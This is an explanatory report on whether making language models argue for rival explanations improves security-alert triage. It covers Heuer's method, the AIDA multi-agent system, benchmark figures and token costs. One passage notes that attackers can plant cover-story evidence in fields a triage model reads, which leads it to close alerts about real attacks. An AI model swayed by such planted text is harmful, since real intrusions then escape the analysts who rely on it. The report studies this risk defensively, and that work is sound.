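# What it costs to make language models argue for alternative explanations when they triage security alerts

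## What is alternative-hypothesis reasoning, and where does it enter alert triage?

A security operations center (SOC) is the team and systems that monitor an organization's computers and handle the alerts that detection software raises. Most alerts come from harmless activity, so someone must first decide whether to close each one as harmless or escalate it to a human analyst for further work. This decision is called alert triage. Large language models now do part of it by reading the alert, searching the logs around it and returning a verdict with reasons.

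Alternative-hypothesis reasoning is a required step in which the model states a rival explanation for the alert and tests it against the evidence before its verdict is final. Before calling a burst of logins an intrusion, the model must try to explain it as ordinary mail traffic, and before closing the alert, it must try to explain it as an attack. The part of the system that argues against the proposed verdict, called the challenge step, adds model calls and time, and it changes how many harmless alerts reach analysts.

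### One alert, from detection rule to verdict

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace of one alert that shows the whole path. The paper's benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays recorded logs from a company network through Wazuh, an open-source security monitoring system. In the trace, one user's account logs in to the mail server seven times in three minutes, always from the same internal address, 172.19.130.4. The mail server writes a log line for each login. Wazuh's rule 9701, which matches successful logins to that server, raises an alert with severity 3 on a scale that runs to 15.

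A rule like this fires often. In the benchmark's main sample of 1,247 alerts, 433 came from rule 9701, and all 433 were benign. The rule correctly matches its pattern, but only local context can show that the activity was legitimate.

The alert then goes into the log store, called a SIEM (security information and event management system), which gathers logs and alerts from many machines and makes them searchable. Up to this point, software has done everything, following rules that people wrote earlier. Larger pipelines add another stage before triage. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) presents such a pipeline, built and tested in a simulated company. Its detectors turn events into weak signals, and a fusion stage combines signals about the same person or machine into a single alert before triage starts.

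The alert then gets its first verdict. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labor, in which tier 1 analysts do the initial triage, tier 2 analysts investigate what tier 1 passes on, and tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden threats and do forensic work. A language model used for triage does some or all of the tier 1 work. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, 2026) describes a workflow in which predefined queries give an overview of the available logs, and the model then picks further queries, extracts the raw evidence and delivers a final verdict. That workflow has no step for arguing against the verdict. A challenge step would come after the model proposes a verdict and before the system acts on it.

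Systems differ in what they do with the verdict. Canale's pipeline closes an alert when the model answers "benign" with a confidence of 0.7 or more, and sends the rest to analysts. Some systems can also contain a threat, which in the mail-login case might mean disabling the account, while others leave all such actions to people. The triage agent in *HESP* (Liu and Wang, 2026) has read-only access to the logs, and its verdicts go to a human analyst.

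Closure deserves the most attention of these outcomes because it usually ends all review. An analyst who receives a harmless alert loses some time but can correct the model's mistake, whereas Tsegai and colleagues note that a closed alert "may receive no further review", even if the attack is real. For the same reason, Liu and Wang call dismissing a real attack the most serious error in triage.

### Heuer's method

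The idea of testing explanations against each other is older than language models. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, and its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out an eight-step procedure. The analyst lists the possible hypotheses and the evidence, then draws a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. The analyst marks each item of evidence as consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis, and removes items that fit every hypothesis. The analyst then reads down the columns and tries to disprove each hypothesis, checks how much the result depends on a few items that might be wrong or faked, reports the likelihood of all the hypotheses, and names future observations that would change the assessment.

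The method has an unusual counting rule: the most likely hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it, however much evidence supports it. Supporting evidence is easy to find, since a long list of facts will fit almost any reasonable story. Evidence matters when it helps separate the hypotheses, a property Heuer calls diagnosticity. For example, a doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but can tell little about which illness it is.

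Applied to the mail logins, with the evidence from the published trace and illustrative ratings, the matrix looks like this:

| Evidence | Mail client reconnecting | Intruder already inside, with a stolen password | Intruder guessing the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven successful logins in three minutes | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| All from one internal address | consistent | consistent | consistent |
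| No failed login | consistent | consistent | inconsistent |
| No other activity tying the account to an attack | consistent | weakly inconsistent | weakly inconsistent |
| **Evidence against** | none | one weak item | two items |

The model that investigated this alert first classified it as an attack, with a confidence of 0.95, mainly because the logins came too close together for a person to be typing them. That timing is in the top row, and it fits the explanations in all three columns. A reconnecting mail client is the best explanation because no evidence counts against it, and the benchmark's hidden label is also benign.

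The log store holds little evidence against the hypothesis in the middle column, a stolen password, so it is neither proved nor disproved. Heuer warns against dropping hypotheses in this state, especially deception, because a well-planned deception leaves little evidence. A further query could help, such as checking whether 172.19.130.4 is the user's own workstation. A good rival explanation is often useful because it suggests a query like this one.

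HESP comes close to implementing Heuer's matrix in software. Its controller keeps a ledger of candidate causes outside the language model and records whether each observation supports, counts against or is neutral toward each cause. It also updates the probability of each cause by Bayes' rule. After observation *o*, the new probability of cause *h* is proportional to *p*(*h*) × *P*(*o* | *h*), where *p*(*h*) is the current probability of *h* and *P*(*o* | *h*) is the chance of seeing *o* if *h* is true. In one worked case, a spike of failed logins and web errors starts with nine candidates at 0.111 each. Two queries return normal results and leave three candidates at 0.327 each. A third query finds an administration panel open to the network without a password, which raises that cause to 0.966. The controller picks the query expected to remove the most uncertainty per unit of cost.

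Heuer acknowledges in his chapter that none of this guarantees a right answer, and a ledger cannot lead to a cause that is missing from its list. Spring and Illari (2018), in *Review of Human Decision-making during Incident Analysis*, found Heuer's methods clearly relevant to computer incidents, especially for judging whether someone has planted evidence. They also found the advice too broad to guide an investigation step by step, so designers of triage systems have to supply that detail themselves.

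### Why anyone wants the step

The first reason is that models tend to settle on an explanation early. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) uses the term premature commitment for an agent adopting one interpretation at the start and thereby shutting out useful revision. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured a similar effect on made-up research questions with no security content. They kept the same documents on the first results page and changed only their order. Putting the document for the wrong answer first raised adoption of that answer by 26 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and by 45.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, the effect was undetectable in nine of the ten models tested. A triage agent, like the searching agents in that experiment, chooses its next query based on the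 last result. The second reason is that an attacker can write to some of the fields the model reads and can plant evidence for a harmless explanation. Canale found that such cover stories made a triage model close more alerts about real attacks.

Neither reason shows that the step works. Xiao and Yu also tested instructions to seek counter-evidence and found that a model could open more of that evidence and still answer less accurately.

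### Four forms of the challenge step

The form that uses the least compute is a line in the prompt telling the model to write a benign account and a malicious account of the alert before it chooses. One model writes both in one context (the text it has in view), and often in one call, so the alternative comes from the same reasoning as the account it favors.

In self-review, the model reaches a verdict, then criticizes it in the same context and may revise it. Tsegai and colleagues tested two well-known versions. In Self-Refine, the model critiques its own investigation and decision. In Chain-of-Verification, it writes checking questions, answers them and then reconsiders. The reviewer has already read the whole argument for the first verdict, which may sway it. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for longer investigations, includes one agent that separates the two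 roles a little. A critic model prompted as a senior analyst lists the gaps in a draft report, and the original agent goes back to fill them.

A separate challenger works in its own context, which contains the alert, the proposed verdict and the retrieved evidence, but none of the private reasoning behind the verdict. In the simplest arrangement, the challenger, whose job is to find fault, also makes the final decision. When Tsegai and colleagues ran their system this way, it escalated more benign alerts.

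The fullest form adds a judge. In AIDA, Tsegai and colleagues' version, a model called the Strategist gathers evidence and must commit to a written verdict. The Adversary may then object that the evidence contradicts the verdict or that specific evidence is missing. The Judge checks both arguments against the record and either decides or orders another round of searching, up to three rounds in total. In the mail-login case, the Adversary objected that the record showed no failed logins or logins from outside, and that a reconnecting mail client produces repeated logins from one internal address. The Judge overturned the Strategist's verdict and closed the alert in the first round.

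### Doubting "benign" and doubting "malicious"

"Make the model consider the alternative" is ambiguous because the alternative depends on the verdict being challenged. If the proposed verdict is "benign", the alternative is an attack, and a successful challenge escalates an alert that would have been closed. This can catch attacks that would have been missed, but it also produces false escalations, which are benign alerts sent to an analyst. If the proposed verdict is "malicious", the alternative is a harmless explanation, and a successful challenge closes an alert that would have been escalated. This saves analysts work but risks closing a real attack.

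A challenge step that reviews only closures can lengthen the analysts' queue but never shorten it, and the reverse is true of a step that reviews only escalations. Anyone reporting how the step affects the number of false alarms therefore has to state which verdicts it challenges and how hard.

There are good reasons to doubt both closures and escalations. A search that finds nothing is weak support for closing an alert, since the model may have searched for the wrong thing. Plenty of innocent behavior also looks bad. LEGION's simulated companies, for example, include employees who log in from a foreign address and an unknown device while traveling, and only knowledge of the employee distinguishes this from the use of a stolen account. AIDA's instructions require the Adversary to check whether a closure rests on an actual harmless explanation or merely on a lack of further evidence, and whether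 an escalation rests on evidence about the alert itself or only on other suspicious activity on the same machine. Closing an alert requires stronger support than escalating it.

However, the instructions alone don't determine which way the verdicts will move. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, AIDA's Judge overturned 31 of 1,247 proposed verdicts, all from escalation to closure. This is probably because the Strategist's prompt already treats closing as the riskier choice, so the system tends to escalate too often before any challenge begins, and the challenge removes some of the unnecessary escalations.

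The effect of self-review without a set direction is harder to predict. On the same alerts, Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, 73 of them from closure to escalation. Chain-of-Verification changed 157, with 79 going from escalation to closure and 78 from closure to escalation, so its queue stayed almost the same length but contained different alerts. Most of the changes in both methods were for the worse.

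### The measures, on ten alerts

Suppose ten alerts arrive, two from attacks and eight benign. The model escalates one attack alert and two benign ones. It closes the other seven, including the second attack alert.

Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks, here one in three. Recall is the share of attack-related alerts that the system escalates, here one in two. The false-positive rate is the share of benign alerts that it escalates, here two in eight. Investigation load is the share of all alerts that reach an analyst, here three in ten. The table adds two possible challenge steps. One challenges closures and reopens the missed attack along with two benign alerts. The other challenges escalations and closes the two benign alerts that the system had escalated.

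| | First verdicts | After doubting "benign" | After doubting "malicious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks escalated (of 2) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Benign alerts escalated (of 8) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Precision | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| Recall | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Investigation load | 30% | 60% | 10% |

Precision is the same in the first two columns although the analysts' work has doubled, so precision alone cannot show the drawbacks of a challenge step. Load alone is also insufficient, because a system that closes every alert has a load of zero but misses every attack. The result in the last column also reflects some luck, since recall would have fallen to zero if the challenge had closed the one escalated attack as well.

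Precision is higher in the toy example than it would be with fewer attacks, which make up a fifth of its alerts. This share, called the base rate, was 18% in the main ALERT-BENCH sample, but Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one working SOC in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate, 10,000 alerts include one linked to an attack. A system that catches it with a false-positive rate of 1% also sends analysts about 100 benign alerts, so its precision is about 1%.

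Practitioners often call any benign alert a "false positive", so the verdict FALSE_POSITIVE in AIDA's prompts means "close this". The false-positive rate, however, counts benign alerts that the system failed to close. Studies also differ in how they measure recall. Tsegai and colleagues count alerts, while Canale counts whole attacks and treats an attack as missed only if none of its alerts reaches an analyst.

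## Does arguing for another explanation make verdicts more accurate?

In the most direct test so far, Tsegai and colleagues put the same alerts through five common ways of organizing a model's reasoning and then through AIDA, their system with an Adversary and a Judge. Triage got worse when a model was asked to review its own verdict. Using a separate challenger improved triage, almost entirely by removing false escalations. The larger gain was in attacks caught, and it came from an earlier stage, before anything had challenged the verdict.

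### The benchmark and the five styles

ALERT-BENCH uses AIT-LDSv2, a public collection of company-network logs that labels events from staged attacks. Tsegai and colleagues drew their main sample of 1,247 alerts from four days of these logs and roughly kept the natural mix, with 1,022 benign alerts and 225 attack alerts. Of the attack alerts, 126 come from directory enumeration, in which an attacker requests many likely web addresses to see which exist, and 94 come from a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. Only three come from scans for open network services, and two from an intruder gaining administrator rights.

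The model receives one alert and has to find any other evidence itself. It can look up alerts by rule, machine and time, search for events that mention a particular address or user, count alerts over a period, or look for spikes and rare combinations. It then closes or escalates the alert, and a program compares the verdict with the hidden label. A model can fail by misreading the evidence or by never finding it, and the transcripts can show which happened.

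All five styles ran on the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and decides in a single pass. ReAct makes up to five searches and chooses each one after reading the previous result. Self-Consistency runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict. Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification investigate and then review their own work.

The study compares the styles by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

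F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when both parts are high. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| Style | Attack alerts escalated (of 225) | Benign alerts escalated (of 1,022) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 134 | 1 | 0.744 |
| ReAct | 109 | 15 | 0.625 |
| Self-Consistency | 103 | 3 | 0.622 |
| Self-Refine, before its review | 116 | 8 | 0.665 |
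| Self-Refine, after its review | 110 | 65 | 0.550 |
| Chain-of-Verification, before its review | 121 | 16 | 0.669 |
| Chain-of-Verification, after its review | 67 | 69 | 0.371 |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest style, did best, and it beat each of the others by more than chance would explain. Almost all its errors were attack alerts that it closed. It closed 91 of these, or 40.4% of them, and made only one false escalation.

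Both reviews made verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. After either review, the model caught fewer attacks and made more false escalations, so the reviews did not simply make it more suspicious.

Most of the attacks missed under one style were caught under another. The model escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts under at least one of the five styles and missed only 26 under all five. But a system that escalated an alert whenever any style did would also send analysts 143 benign alerts.

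### Empty searches and stale evidence

Many of the missed attacks followed searches that found nothing. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Direct-Prompt showed a smaller gap, closing 80.0% and 27.6% respectively. The models seem to have treated an empty result as evidence that the activity was harmless, although it only means that one query matched nothing.

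Closing alerts when a search finds no records looks successful as long as most alerts are benign. Across the five styles, 1,148 investigations found no records and ended in closure. Of those closures, 937 were correct and 211 (18%) were missed attacks. Attacks made up the same share of the whole sample, so an empty search gave almost no information about whether an alert was an attack.

More searching did not solve the problem, because each extra search is another chance to find nothing. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when no search came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. On the 120 attack alerts where both Direct-Prompt and ReAct found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79, so they judged evidence about equally well once they had it. These are correlations, and an attack that leaves few traces may be hard to recognize for other reasons too. But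 four of the five styles also retrieved fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one, which is consistent with these results.

Self-review starts from the same limited evidence as the original verdict. In 74 of the 95 cases where Self-Refine changed its verdict, the model fetched no new records during the review and only reinterpreted logs it had already seen. This can fix a mistake in reasoning, but it cannot supply a log record that no search has retrieved.

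Work outside security suggests that who does the review also matters. *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026), which studies questions containing false facts, warns that a model revising alone may reject valid content along with the errors because it stays within its original line of reasoning. The paper proposes having a separate reviewer criticize the answer and check for overcorrection.

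*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) measured how models respond to counterarguments. It scored them by taking the share of wrong answers they changed and subtracting the share of right answers they changed. The score was highest, at 24.6 points, when the model judged the two competing answers in a new session. Casual, confident pushback persuaded models 84.5% of the time, but they changed right answers as well as wrong ones. In triage, a challenger that objects to every verdict in the same conversation could easily cause the model to abandon correct verdicts too.

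### How AIDA works

AIDA gives the challenge to a separate Adversary, which cannot see the Strategist's reasoning. For each alert, AIDA opens a ledger, a running record that the system can add to but whose earlier entries it cannot change. When the Strategist requests a search, the Executor, which is ordinary software without a language model, checks the request, runs it and retries it after a temporary failure. It then logs whether the search found records, found nothing or failed to run.

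The Strategist treats a search that returns nothing as an open gap unless it has other grounds for a harmless explanation. It can make up to five searches in a round. Its verdict must cite the ledger entries that support it and state a confidence.

The Adversary first checks that the facts cited for the verdict are in the ledger, and it scores the strength of its objection from 0 to 1. It cannot run searches. Its instructions allow it to agree with the verdict, so it acts more like an auditor than a devil's advocate who must always oppose.

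The Judge needs concrete signs of malicious activity to escalate an alert. It can close an alert only with positive evidence of a harmless explanation, or after an investigation complete enough to justify closing without one.

Of the 1,247 alerts, AIDA escalated 218 attack alerts and 12 benign ones, for an F1 of 0.958. It missed seven attack alerts (3.1%), compared with 91 (40.4%) for Direct-Prompt. AIDA caught 86 of the 91 that Direct-Prompt had closed, but it used more than six times as many tokens.

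### Where the improvement came from

The argument between Adversary and Strategist can't explain why those attacks were caught, because the Judge's 31 reversals all closed benign alerts. Every investigation also ended in its first round, so no objection led to a further search.

The Strategist had therefore already picked out the same 218 attack alerts before the Adversary saw anything. It would also have escalated 43 benign alerts, and the challenge reduced that number to 12. This raised F1 from 0.897 for the Strategist's verdicts to 0.958 for the final ones. All 31 reversals were correct, but they improved only precision.

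The Adversary did not prevent any of AIDA's seven missed attacks. It had rated its own objection at 0.2 or lower in every case where the Judge upheld the Strategist, including all seven wrong closures. Three of the seven were nearly impossible to decide from the log line alone, because it matched a line from benign activity except for its time and process number.

Tsegai and colleagues also removed parts of the system and reran it on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them from attacks. The counts are again calculated from the published rates.

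| Who makes the final decision | Attack alerts escalated (of 54) | Benign alerts escalated (of 246) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Strategist, with no review | 50 | 5 | 0.917 |
| The Adversary, after reading the verdict | 51 | 9 | 0.895 |
| The Judge, with no Adversary | 52 | 4 | 0.946 |
| The Judge, after the Adversary's challenge | 50 | 1 | 0.952 |

The full system and the Strategist alone caught the same number of attacks. Their F1 scores differ by 0.035, with a 95% interval from −0.004 to 0.093. This interval includes zero, so the smaller experiment does not establish that the review helped. The evidence that the Adversary itself helped is weaker still, because adding it to the Judge raised F1 by 0.006, with an interval from −0.020 to 0.061.

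The clearest result is that verdicts became less accurate when the Adversary made the final decision. False escalations rose from one to nine, and the interval for the loss in F1, from 0.008 to 0.131, excludes zero. The Adversary decided poorly even though all 31 of its objections in the main run were right. One likely reason is that it is instructed to set a high bar for closing alerts, which leads to extra escalations when no Judge checks the result.

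It is harder to explain why the Strategist caught 218 attack alerts and ReAct only 109, since both used GPT-4.1 and the same search tools and could make five searches in a round. The main differences are the Executor's handling of results and the Strategist's instructions. Besides treating closure as the riskier choice, those instructions tell the model to try other queries when a search returns little, and not to take a lack of supporting events as evidence that an alert is benign. They also state that the suspicious request itself is often the only signal of a scan.

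The Strategist accordingly made more searches before closing an alert (4.79 on average) than before escalating one (2.27). It got an empty result in only 10 of the 225 attack investigations, compared with 97 to 208 for the five simpler styles. Part of that difference may be because a model that escalates after two searches has fewer chances to get an empty result.

Direct-Prompt and ReAct never received these instructions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the Executor and the ledger. The strict closing rule is also arguably a mild form of alternative-hypothesis reasoning, because it makes the model look for a harmless explanation instead of assuming one. But the Strategist applies the rule during its own investigation, so a team could adopt it without building a challenger.

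### How far the benchmark can carry these results

The attack alerts in the main sample are unusually easy to separate from the benign ones. Two Wazuh rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign alerts in the sample. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules and closed everything else would miss five attack alerts, cause no false escalations and reach an F1 of 0.989, higher than AIDA's.

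The filter has an unfair advantage, since nobody could have chosen those rules so confidently without seeing the labels. Still, it shows that taking a suspicious web request seriously, even when nothing around it looks wrong, is enough by itself to catch nearly every attack here. The Strategist's prompt contains that lesson, and Tsegai and colleagues had calibrated the prompts on 170 other alerts from the same scenario. AIDA caught one of the five attack alerts that did not come from web scanning.

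A second, somewhat harder scenario covers five days and adds password cracking, remote commands, data theft and the upload of a web shell, a small program that lets an intruder control a server through its website. With the same prompts, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and escalated two benign ones out of 317, for an F1 of 0.927.

The agents divided the work as before. The Strategist proposed escalating seven harmless mail logins, and the Judge closed all seven after the Adversary objected. In the one missed attack, the Strategist had searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan and had found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge both accepted the closure. A challenger that sees only the retrieved evidence can easily miss what the investigator's search missed.

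This second test includes only 20 attack alerts, and its logs come from the same collection. Tsegai and colleagues report only AIDA's results there, so it is unclear whether the simpler styles would have performed as poorly as they did in the main sample. They propose testing on independently collected SOC logs next.

### What happened when people tried it

Heuer designed his method for human analysts, and a randomized trial has tested it on them. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) assigned 50 analysts from a British intelligence organization to either half a day of training in the method or a comparison group that worked in its own way. Each analyst had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man (such as his age group and languages),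 and the percentage of each tribe's members that each fact described.

The training made no measurable difference to the answers. Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose the right tribe, as did eight of the 24 in the comparison group who gave a conclusion. All the trained analysts drew up the matrix, but only 16 reached a final conclusion that agreed with it. Only five followed Heuer's rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis.

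*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities that the same analysts gave for each tribe. The average error was 0.26 with the method and 0.21 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Random guesses would have produced an error of 0.33. The training made analysts much better at rating how useful each fact was, which Heuer calls diagnosticity, but did not make their final judgments more accurate. The correlation between their ratings and a statistical measure of usefulness was 0.68, against 0.17 in the comparison group.

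One possible reason is that Heuer's matrix has no place for base rates, which determine the most likely answer in this task. The tribe called Conda makes up 30% of the population and the tribe called Acanda only 5%, so Conda is more likely even though the 12 facts alone fit Acanda slightly better. If the facts are independent of each other, Bayes' rule gives Conda a probability of 46% and Acanda 8%. Only three of the trained analysts used the base rates, compared with 13 in the comparison group. A triage model that compares an attack with a harmless explanation only by how well each fits the logs will make the same mistake, and because attacks are rare, it will treat too many alerts as attacks.

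The trial's 50 participants were too few to detect a modest benefit, and they had worked as analysts for only 14 months on average. An earlier experiment with 24 people, which Dhami and colleagues review, found that the method reduced bias toward a favored hypothesis among people with no analytic experience, but not among those who had some. More importantly for triage, the tribe task supplied all the evidence at the start. In a SOC, considering a rival explanation can lead to another search, and the trial could not measure that possible benefit.

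Analysts who received guidance on what to look for did improve. In *‘Give Me Structure’*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) worked with a commercial SOC in the Netherlands to write a process for tier 1 analysts, with 13 steps in four stages. The steps cover how specific the detection rule is, what other alerts surround the one being judged, how the affected machine behaved and whether an attack succeeded. None requires analysts to propose a rival explanation. Ten newly hired analysts, five of them trained in the process, each judged 80 alerts, and the researchers scored their answers on a subset that a senior analyst had labeled.

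Accuracy was 92% with the process and 82% without it. The entire difference came from alerts that deserved escalation, where the trained group was right in 39 of 44 judgments and the other group in 29 of 44. On the remaining alerts, each group was right in 53 of 56.

The analysts' notes suggest how this happened. Those without the process often closed an alert after checking a single fact. One dismissed traffic from an infected machine to its controller because it contained fewer than 50 packets, a threshold that the SOC associated with password guessing. Others dismissed an alert because its type was usually harmless, while analysts using the process looked at the surrounding alerts and found that it belonged to an attack. But the process also misled one analyst, who escalated a harmless scan because a single step lacked evidence, even though almost every other step pointed to closing the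 alert.

This matches the pattern in AIDA, where a better investigation found the extra attacks, but the human evidence is fairly weak. Kersten and colleagues put the first five recruits in the trained group and the next five in the other, instead of assigning them at random. Two of the five analysts without the process did about as well as those with it, so the other three account for most of the gap. The attacks the researchers added to the data all involved malware.

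### Newer models

GPT-4.1 is an old model, and later models may review their own work better. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment that inserted errors into models' reasoning and let them continue. All the models sometimes noticed the errors and recovered, but only DeepSeek's R1, which was specially trained in step-by-step reasoning, avoided a meaningful loss of accuracy. This gives some reason to expect better self-review from reasoning models. This evidence is less relevant to triage, where the problem is often a missing record, which a model can't find by rereading its reasoning. Xiao and Yu also tested much newer models than GPT-4.1, and an instruction to seek counter-evidence could still lower accuracy in their experiments.

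Better models also leave fewer mistakes to correct. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, tested 11 models on 135 alert-triage scenarios and 25 longer investigations. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet clearly outperformed earlier models, especially on the more complex tasks. If a newer model already searches well and does not take an empty result as proof, Direct-Prompt's 40.4% miss rate overstates what a SOC would gain by replacing a simple prompt with something like AIDA.

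The direction of the errors may also differ between studies. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five frontier models on system logs from 51 attack and benign scenarios. These models tended to flag benign activity as malicious, often because of an unusual file name or a burst of activity, whereas GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt closed too many alerts in ALERT-BENCH. Part of this difference may come from the tasks. Anand and colleagues gave the models a targeted set of logs, so the models could not mistake a search with no results for evidence that the activity was benign.

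A model that too readily classifies alerts as malicious gives a challenger more false escalations to remove, which is the one thing AIDA's challenge did well. However, Anand and colleagues also found that the same prompt change could help one model and hurt another on the same task and data. AIDA's results similarly depend on the model it uses. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, made more correct verdicts wrong than wrong verdicts correct when the Judge sent it back for further rounds.

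## How many tokens and how much time does it add?

On GPT-4.1, AIDA used 33,942 tokens per alert, compared with 5,075 for Direct-Prompt. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and providers charge for every token a model reads or writes. Tsegai and colleagues report a cost of about $0.109 per alert for AIDA and $0.016 for Direct-Prompt, a difference of about nine cents. AIDA took 12.7 seconds per alert.

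Using more tokens did not reliably improve triage. Chain-of-Verification used 33,438 tokens and cost $0.107 per alert, almost as much as AIDA, but its verdicts were the least accurate in the study. Self-Consistency investigated each alert three times, using 28,002 tokens in total, but caught fewer attacks than a single pass.

### Where the extra tokens come from

Writing out a rival explanation takes few tokens, perhaps a few hundred for a paragraph on each side. Resending the case takes far more. The model keeps nothing between calls, so each call must include the instructions, the alert and the evidence again, and the provider charges for all of it as input.

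Extra searches therefore cost more than the text they return. Suppose the instructions and the alert take up *b* tokens, and each search returns *e* tokens. The model reads *b* tokens before its first search, *b* + *e* before its second, and so on. By the time it has made *n* searches and given a verdict, it has read

(*n* + 1) × *b* + *e* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens. If *b* is 1,000 and *e* is 500, two searches mean 4,500 tokens of reading and five searches mean 13,500. AIDA slows this growth by giving the Strategist only the newest result in full, with short summaries of the earlier ones.

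The Adversary and the Judge then each read the evidence again, and each has its own long instructions. AIDA makes 4.3 searches per alert on average. It calls the model once for each search, once for the Strategist's verdict, and once each for the Adversary and the Judge, or about seven times in all. If the calls all take about the same time, the Adversary and the Judge account for three or four of the 12.7 seconds.

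The Strategist searches more before closing an alert, so benign alerts take the most searches. In a SOC where nearly all alerts are benign, the average would rise from 4.3 searches to about 4.8.

Repeat rounds can add many more tokens and much more time, because each one gives the Strategist another five searches. An alert that goes through all three rounds can take 15 searches and 24 model calls. None of the GPT-4.1 investigations in the main run went past the first round, so the published figures include no repeats. Investigations with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model, went to further rounds more often, and those rounds corrected seven wrong verdicts without making any right verdict wrong.

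When Tsegai and colleagues removed roles from AIDA and reran it on 300 alerts, they also recorded the tokens.

| Roles in the system | Tokens per alert | Compared with the Strategist alone |
|---|---|---|
| Strategist | 6,737 | 1.0 times |
| Strategist and Adversary | 14,589 | 2.2 times |
| Strategist and Judge | 15,383 | 2.3 times |
| Strategist, Adversary and Judge | 36,988 | 5.5 times |

The Strategist alone used only a third more tokens than Direct-Prompt, although it accounted for nearly all the extra attacks that AIDA caught. Adding either the Adversary or the Judge increased the total by about 8,000 tokens. Adding both should then bring the total to around 23,000, but the full system used almost 37,000. The published totals don't explain the extra 14,000 tokens. The difference is unlikely to come from the single objection included in the Judge's input in the full system, or from repeat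 rounds, since the main run had none.

Adding the second of the two roles, Judge or Adversary, uses far more tokens than adding the first. Adding the Adversary to a system that already has a Judge takes 21,605 more tokens per alert, and the resulting gain in F1 was indistinguishable from zero in the experiment. Adding the Judge to a system that already has an Adversary takes slightly more, 22,399 tokens, but clearly raised F1.

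### How firm the dollar figures are

OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* page lists prices of $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. The published costs for Direct-Prompt, Chain-of-Verification and AIDA all equal their token counts multiplied by $3.20 per million, which is the average price when exactly 80% of the tokens are input. Three such different designs are unlikely to have the same split by chance, so Tsegai and colleagues probably assumed that split when they estimated the costs.

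The timing also suggests that 20% is too high a share for output. At that share, AIDA would have generated about 6,800 tokens in 12.7 seconds, or more than 500 per second, with searches in between. Hosted models of GPT-4.1's generation usually generate tokens much more slowly. If output made up only 5% of the tokens, AIDA would cost about $0.078 per alert and Direct-Prompt about $0.012. Both would be more than a quarter cheaper than the published figures, and AIDA would still cost between six and seven times as much as Direct-Prompt.

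### CORTEX, a system without rival hypotheses

A second set of measurements comes from *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that divides the work among four kinds of agent without having them argue. An orchestrator manages the process, and a behavior-analysis agent decides which of seven investigation workflows fit the alert. Evidence agents then run the checks for each of those workflows. To check for impossible travel, for example, they look for logins more than 500 miles apart in too short a time. A reasoning agent combines the findings into a report and escalates the alert if any workflow calls for it.

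The test data came from real SOC investigations in more than ten scenarios, with names and addresses replaced. Wei and colleagues compared CORTEX with a single model that read only the alert, and with a single agent that had the same tools and tool-use limit.

| | One model, no tools | One agent with tools | CORTEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per alert | 2,100 | 4,152 | 23,600 |
| Tool calls per alert | 0 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
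| Median time per alert | 28 s | 44.6 s | 152.4 s |
| F1 on alerts that needed action | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| False-positive rate | 29.8% | 24.9% | 14.2% |

CORTEX used 5.7 times as many tokens as the tool-using agent and took 3.4 times as long, adding 107.8 seconds per alert. Wei and colleagues attribute the increases mainly to messages between agents and fuller tool outputs. The token ratio is close to the one between AIDA and Direct-Prompt, although the systems and data have little in common.

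CORTEX's agents cross-check evidence, but none of them has to state a rival explanation or argue against a verdict. Its results therefore measure the effect of splitting triage among specialized agents, and arguing in a challenge step could add more or less time and token use than that. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of dividing the labor from that of the workflows' calibrated checks, which may account for much of the reduction in false positives.

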